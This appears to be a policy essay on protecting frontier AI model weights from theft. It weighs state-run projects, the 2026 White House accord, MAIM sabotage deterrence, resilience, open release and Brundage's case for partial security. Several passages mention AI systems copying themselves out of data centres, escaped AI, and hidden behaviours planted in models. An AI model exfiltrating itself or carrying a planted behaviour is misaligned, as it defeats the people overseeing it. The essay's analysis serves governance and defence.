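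Their evidence for the worst claims is weak. In an earlier investigation, insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. But the public cases they list are Chinese attempts to hack OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer's theft of trade secrets, and the theft of a Microsoft key that protected cloud data. None of these shows that anyone took model weights, and later official reviews found no confirmed case. The anonymous insiders may know about thefts that never became public, but outsiders can't check their accounts.

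Harris and Harris want a new data centre with security designed in from the start, and a counterintelligence effort that disrupts similar projects in rival countries. In April 2025 they thought work on a site might need to begin within months. They also admit that state control alone wouldn't make a project secure. Many data-centre components come from China, and factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips. A project built with today's parts could therefore include Chinese equipment designed for spying or sabotage, and moving the supply chain to the United States would take years.

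### Safeguards for a state project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AI development, but asks how it could do so less dangerously. She notes that the president might not have to buy any company. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and control the distribution of essential supplies. It could reserve so much compute for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether courts or Congress would allow this is disputed.

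Her safeguards are based partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Several are meant to get bad news to the people in charge:

- Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever the compute behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. They would have to report an ability well before it became dangerous enough to stop the work.
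- Staff who disagreed with a decision could have someone else argue their case anonymously, and the project would have to resolve the complaint as well as record it.
- Urgent warnings would go straight to the top of government. A US system for this, called CRITIC, cut the average time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year.

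The project would need approval for important steps, such as training a new model, from a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. Separate teams would estimate the risk of catastrophe and check whether the project was managing it. Another team would prepare for emergencies, including theft of the weights, a military threat from a rival, and an attempt by people inside the project to seize power.

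Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leaders to be able to abandon the race if they find they can't make the system safe. A theft would make stopping much harder, because a rival would then have their model. The emergency plan for a theft would therefore need to specify whether to speed up or open negotiations.

### The case against a state project

Merging companies into a single project can reduce the chance of a theft, despite the common objection that it would give spies a single target. In the earlier example, each of three companies was likely to keep its models safe, but the chance that all three would was only 61%, so one project with a higher chance than that would be safer. But a state would concentrate its effort on that project, and a successful spy could find the methods of all three companies in one place. The merger would therefore make a theft less likely only if the project were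 much better protected than the companies were, and it would make a theft more damaging.

A government project set up in an emergency might not be better protected than the companies. Its staff, including any spies, would come from the companies and work in existing data centres until new ones were ready. The government's record is also mixed, since hackers have stolen millions of its security clearance files.

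Rivals might also see a state project as preparation for an attack. Harris and Harris want to use new AI capabilities against foreign projects as soon as those capabilities are available, and a government that expects this has a strong reason to steal the technology or sabotage the site first. Hastings-Woodhouse expects threats of military action as a project nears its goal. She wants a plan that preserves other countries' sovereignty and gives them no reason to retaliate, but concedes that such a plan may be impossible. But governments would find it easier to negotiate limits on a project they controlled than on several private ones.

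The most serious objection is that a state project could give a few officials enormous power. Harris and Harris, who favour deep government involvement, share this worry. They propose something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. They also propose a plan for eventually sharing its benefits with the public. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse describes would also help, but only if the president couldn't replace its members when they objected.

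Critics of the companies reply that private control concentrates power as well. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country can't leave "in the hands of oligarchs". His case is about who controls the technology, so it would apply even if nobody ever stole a model. Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs.

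The Trump administration's interest in ownership has also had little to do with protecting weights. In July, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocked Republicans for giving the federal government stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists. Later, Trump suggested that the government might take a stake in Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after admitting an affair with an executive of Megaspeed whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. According to Horowitz, Nvidia's board reinstated him after pressure from Trump, and the Washington Post reported that Pentagon officials had discussed using the Defense Production Act to push the board. Huang says he doesn't believe she was a spy, and China's foreign ministry calls the allegation unsubstantiated. Political control does not guarantee that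 security comes first, since the government was using its influence to keep a chief executive in his job while his links to a suspected spy were still under investigation.

### Help without a takeover

Governments have several ways to strengthen security without running AI development themselves. The options differ in how much control the government gains.

| Option | How it would help to protect weights | What the government would control |
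|---|---|---|
| Classified threat briefings | Companies learn which methods foreign spies are using | Who gets a clearance |
| A shared security standard with outside tests | Every leading company has to meet the same minimum | The standard, and penalties for falling short |
| Test attacks by government hackers | Companies find weaknesses before a foreign state does | Knowledge of the companies' weak points |
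| Secure data centres that the government owns and companies use | Companies share buildings they couldn't each afford | Who gets space, and on what terms |
| A golden share, which carries a veto over some decisions | Not directly, though the government could block a dangerous sale or release | Major company decisions |

Brianna Rosen wants the companies to get classified briefings, which are the cheapest option and the easiest to reverse. But many of the engineers who would have to act on a briefing are foreign nationals without clearances, so a company might know about a threat and be unable to tell the people who run the affected system.

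A shared standard would do more if someone outside the industry set it. If the largest companies wrote it, they could choose measures suited to their own buildings and software, and smaller rivals would have to copy them. Government hackers could then test whether the defences worked. Neither a written standard nor an auditor without classified knowledge of foreign hacking methods can fully do this.

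The United States has a precedent for public ownership of infrastructure. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, recalls that the government began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, during the First World War. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to buy the factories and lease the dam. Congress refused, and later set up the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which extended public control over electricity in the region. Kim reports that some advocates now want government to take a larger part in managing computing capacity, electricity, data, and AI models for defence and codebreaking.

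A government-owned data centre operator modelled on the Tennessee Valley Authority could let several developers use secure facilities while still competing to make the best model. But a power company learns little about its customers' secrets, whereas a government that owned the data centre might be able to see the weights inside. Developers would therefore need technical protection against the government as well as against foreign spies. Chips that keep weights encrypted would provide some of that protection, once they are good enough.

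### US policy after the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of oversight, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company would monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for the whole system.

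None of the four layers mentions the theft of model weights. The accord's discussion of cybersecurity is mainly about dangers that models might create, and it asks companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in ...". That could cover an AI system that tried to copy itself out of a data centre, but not theft by a spy. A company could ask its auditor to examine its defences against theft, but the accord doesn't require this.

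The accord is also voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories will meet to develop standards, which could eventually become law. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Their companies run data centres that host other developers' models, so any later agreement on weight security would need to include them.

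On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates policy. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it won't operate as a research laboratory, so it is not the state project Aschenbrenner expected. Clayton had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's proper role.

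The force comes closer to addressing weight security than the accord does. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the force will review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to improve the federal response under existing powers. The force could recommend that companies report stolen weights, which California's law doesn't always require. But if it is limited to existing powers, it probably can't impose a security level on private companies. Clayton also oversees the agencies that know most about foreign spies, so he is well placed to arrange the briefings that Rosen wants. His stated priority is to keep the United States ahead, and he told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

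The Justice Department created its own task force in October and announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI, including misuse by foreign states. Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. Prosecutors can punish an employee who sells a model, but they can do little to an intelligence officer in another country, and they can't retrieve a stolen copy.

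Meanwhile, the administration has disbanded a strike force that the Justice and Commerce Departments had set up to fight technology theft. Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) relays a New York Times investigation, based on court records and more than 20 interviews, which found that foreign spies were targeting AI companies more often and more aggressively. The spies came from Russia and Persian Gulf states as well as China, and some worked for corporate competitors. In late 2026, then, the companies are at greater risk of getting too little help from Washington than of being taken over in the name of security.

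Congress may change this. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will take control in January 2027 and plan to propose AI rules, although Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants mandatory audits for every frontier developer. Lawmakers could extend those audits to cover protection against weight theft and exempt smaller companies, but the auditors would need government help to judge whether a defence could stop a state. Clayton's report is due around the beginning of February, a few weeks after the new Congress meets.

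## Which plans could work without strong security?

Plans that rely on a lead, a staged release or a treaty work less well when a state copies the best model. Other strategies assume that rival governments can see into each other's AI projects, that dangerous abilities will spread whatever anyone does, or that they ought to spread. If one of these strategies could succeed with weak security, it would be an alternative for planners who doubt that companies can stop a determined state from copying their models.

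### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat AI chips like uranium. They also expect a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage a government's attempt to build superintelligence alone because they fear that the government will dominate them or lose control of the system. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, threatens retaliation after an attack.

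The sabotage would start with covert interference in a rival's project and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they are describing incentives that governments already have, not recommending attacks.

MAIM works only if a government can act before its rival finishes:

time to notice + time to decide + time to sabotage < breakout time

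Suppose that AI systems have taken over a company's research and need a year to reach superintelligence. If a rival government's spies need three months to confirm this, its leaders one month to decide whether to attack, and its hackers two months to do serious damage, the rival has six months to spare. Much better security might stretch the spying to eight months and the hacking to six. The total would then be 15 months, which is too late. The rival could fire missiles instead, or attack on suspicion before the better security was in place.

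*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, a "dangerously unstable situation". Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Oscar Delaney writes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China might see no need for sabotage if it expected to stay close to the United States in AI, for example by stealing weights.

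MAIM therefore needs security strong enough to keep models from non-state groups but weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). RAND's SL3 would keep out crime syndicates. SL4 might suit MAIM better because it would also stop routine state operations while still letting a great power get in if it made the target a top priority. Delaney lists avoiding SL5 as a possible policy for people who prefer MAIM to an American race, because governments that can still use cyberattacks are less likely to turn to missiles.

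Hendrycks and colleagues take much the same position. They think security that could stop a superpower is implausible, and they want governments to reach an understanding not to harden data centres against each other. But they still want companies to protect their weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, including insiders who might help them. The threat of sabotage can't deter a group that has no data centre to lose. A weakness of this arrangement is that a great power that steals a model may guard it less well than the original developer did, and terrorists could then steal that copy.

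Some security measures interfere with MAIM much less than others.

| Measure | Does it hinder theft of weights? | Does it hide the project? | Does it hinder sabotage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cap on outgoing data | Yes | No | No |
| Two-person approval for access to weights | Yes | No | Only tampering with the weights |
| Air gap | Yes | Partly | Yes, for most remote attacks |
| Underground or scattered data centres | No | Yes | Yes, including missile strikes |

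A cap on outgoing data low enough to delay the theft of a model for two years would still let out a spy's ten-page report in less than a second. A government could therefore protect weights fairly well and still leave its rivals able to see what it was doing. Burying data centres would make this harder for rivals to see, though Hendrycks and Khoja think data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily.

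Protecting the weights could even help deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that governments may get little notice if a rival can reach a dangerous ability with only a little more training of an existing model. A state that has stolen a strong model may be in that position, so weak security could lead to the hidden projects that MAIM is supposed to deter.

### Would governments see enough, and could they do enough?

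Even with weak security, governments may misjudge each other's progress. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek credited better methods, which a government that only counts chips would miss. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold in a rival's work before superintelligence arrived.

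Arnold thinks Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones. If so, weak American security might expose only the American side. He also thinks it is hard to separate spying to measure a rival's progress from stealing secrets to get ahead.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do enough damage. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. If an attack destroyed 11% of the chips in a cluster, a 90-day training run would take about 101 days. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never halted them, though he acknowledges the sample is small.

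Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and effort on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions to other governments. Abecassis prefers to draw the red lines earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Governments can observe much of this from outside, so deterrence would depend less on spies inside AI companies.

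Delaney puts the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months at about 25%. He multiplies three estimates: a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then attack effectively, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. If each were 80%, the result would be 51%, and if each were 50%, it would be 12.5%. By Delaney's estimate, a country that kept its security weak for the sake of deterrence would have about a 75% chance of getting no slowdown of that length.

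Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will develop into a system of inspections and other verification. Governments would then have less need for spies, and so less reason to tolerate weak security. They could admit inspectors and still protect their weights as well as possible. MAIM can therefore work without state-proof security only in its early form, and even then it needs security against everyone except a few great powers.

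### Preparing for abilities to spread

A government could instead assume that dangerous abilities will eventually reach people who want to misuse them, and concentrate on resilience, meaning society's capacity to prevent some misuse, withstand the rest and recover. How well this works depends on the threat.

| Threat | What can help | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software | Fixing flaws with the same models that attackers use, and keeping backups | Old equipment that nobody can update |
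| Weapons made from known diseases | Screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling medicines | Suppliers that don't screen |
| A new disease | Early detection and protective equipment | Vaccines that take months or longer to develop |
| An AI system that has escaped | Checking who rents chips, and which online users are real people | Chip owners who don't check |
| A rival state with far stronger AI | Very little | An advantage in many kinds of weapons at once |

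The defences also have to be ready before the abilities spread. Project Glasswing had about 200 partners after two months. Even if that number had then doubled every month, it would have taken ten more months to pass 200,000, which is longer than open-weight models take to catch up. This comparison is somewhat too pessimistic, because one fix to widely used software protects many organisations that never join such a programme.

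If thieves publish a model's weights or use them to attack at once, defenders lose the time they had to prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat keeping dangerous abilities from rogue actors as a way to gain time for resilience. Security then has to hold only until the defences are in place, which might take months for a software flaw but years for a new disease. Theft by a government that keeps the model secret does less damage to this plan than a public leak, because most attackers still have to wait. The government could still use the model against systems that nobody has fixed yet.

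*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which favours a global halt to dangerous AI development, argues that relying on defensive technology is reckless. Defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, including biological ones. Governments can't deter terrorists who are willing to die, so the defences would have to succeed each time. Strict controls on the supplies needed for such weapons would help but would require much more government involvement.

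This objection is strong against relying on resilience alone but weaker against resilience as a precaution, since companies and governments will need defences whenever security fails.

### Spreading models on purpose

People who fear concentrated power more than misuse may want strong models to spread. If anyone can download the best model, no company or government can dominate the others by being the only one to have it, and nobody needs to steal it. Many supporters of open models, including the companies that signed the July 2026 letter, make milder claims.

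A developer that plans to publish a model doesn't need to keep its weights secret forever, but it does need to stop attackers from altering them. If someone planted a hidden behaviour in the model before its release, every copy would contain it. Delaney suggests that China might insert malicious code into American training runs, or claim to have done so.

Secrecy would still matter before publication. If a government stole a model while the developer was using it only internally, the two would share an advantage that nobody else had. Developers would have to guard their models until publication, or publish them as soon as they worked.

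Publishing the weights doesn't give everyone equal power. A company with 660,000 chips could run 6,600 times as many instances of a model as a group with 100. A government that wanted to spread power would also have to spread access to compute. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, having more AI developers might distribute power more evenly, but AI would probably still cause great economic inequality. People could still try to seize power by other means, such as extortion.

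Diffusion is riskiest when a model could help a few people cause enormous harm. Once the weights are public, society has to rely on resilience, without the extra time that security could have provided. Diffusion therefore needs stronger defences than the other strategies, even though it needs the least secrecy.

### Brundage's case for imperfect security

Some people conclude that if companies can't stop the strongest states, they shouldn't take on the burden of trying. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, half-jokingly calls them "security doomers" in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, but he takes their reasons seriously. Security costs money, but the larger burden is that it slows a company down. A company couldn't sustain a measure that halved its pace of research while its competitors carried on. It may also face no consequences for weak security, because the public may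 never hear about a theft.

Brundage replies that a company doesn't have to protect everything. He would give up on guarding most algorithmic secrets, because they leak too easily, and focus on the weights of the most capable models, matching the protection to each model's sensitivity. Other models could remain open or easy to use. He argues that secret methods are valuable mainly because they help people make better weights or use them more effectively. Making and using weights both require chips, which governments can control more easily than ideas.

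He cites nuclear weapons as evidence that strong protection is possible, since governments keep them both secure and ready to use. He also points to root certificate authorities, the organisations whose digital keys help web browsers check that a site is genuine. Thieves could make billions from some of these keys, yet the authorities routinely protect them while billions of people rely on the system.

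The comparison with digital keys only partly supports Brundage. A root key is short, and its owner rarely has to use it and can keep it offline, while a company runs its model constantly and has to send out a great deal of text. But the owner can use either one without letting it leave a guarded system, and Brundage's argument depends mainly on that similarity.

He also expects the cost of security to fall if companies and governments share the work. Some tools, such as a single login for many services, have made systems both safer and easier to use. He wants governments and philanthropists to help pay for two projects:

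- **Confidential computing** that works with the largest models, and that experts have tested heavily before companies rely on it.
- **Open-source software** that lets employees run a model and train it further without being able to take the weights.

Brundage wants to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it, which is easier than making theft impossible. A state would waste money by spending $1 billion to steal a model that it could train for $200 million. But the comparison applies less to a rival that is short of chips, because it may be unable to train the model at any price.

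Even partial protection can help a company that relies on its lead. In the earlier example of a nine-month lead, reducing the chance of theft from 50% to 25% would raise the expected lead from 5.5 months to 7.25. The company would still have a one-in-four chance of having only two months to do six months of safety work.

Security that only slows a thief down can still reduce the harm from theft, because public models may be just as good by the time the thief has finished copying the weights.
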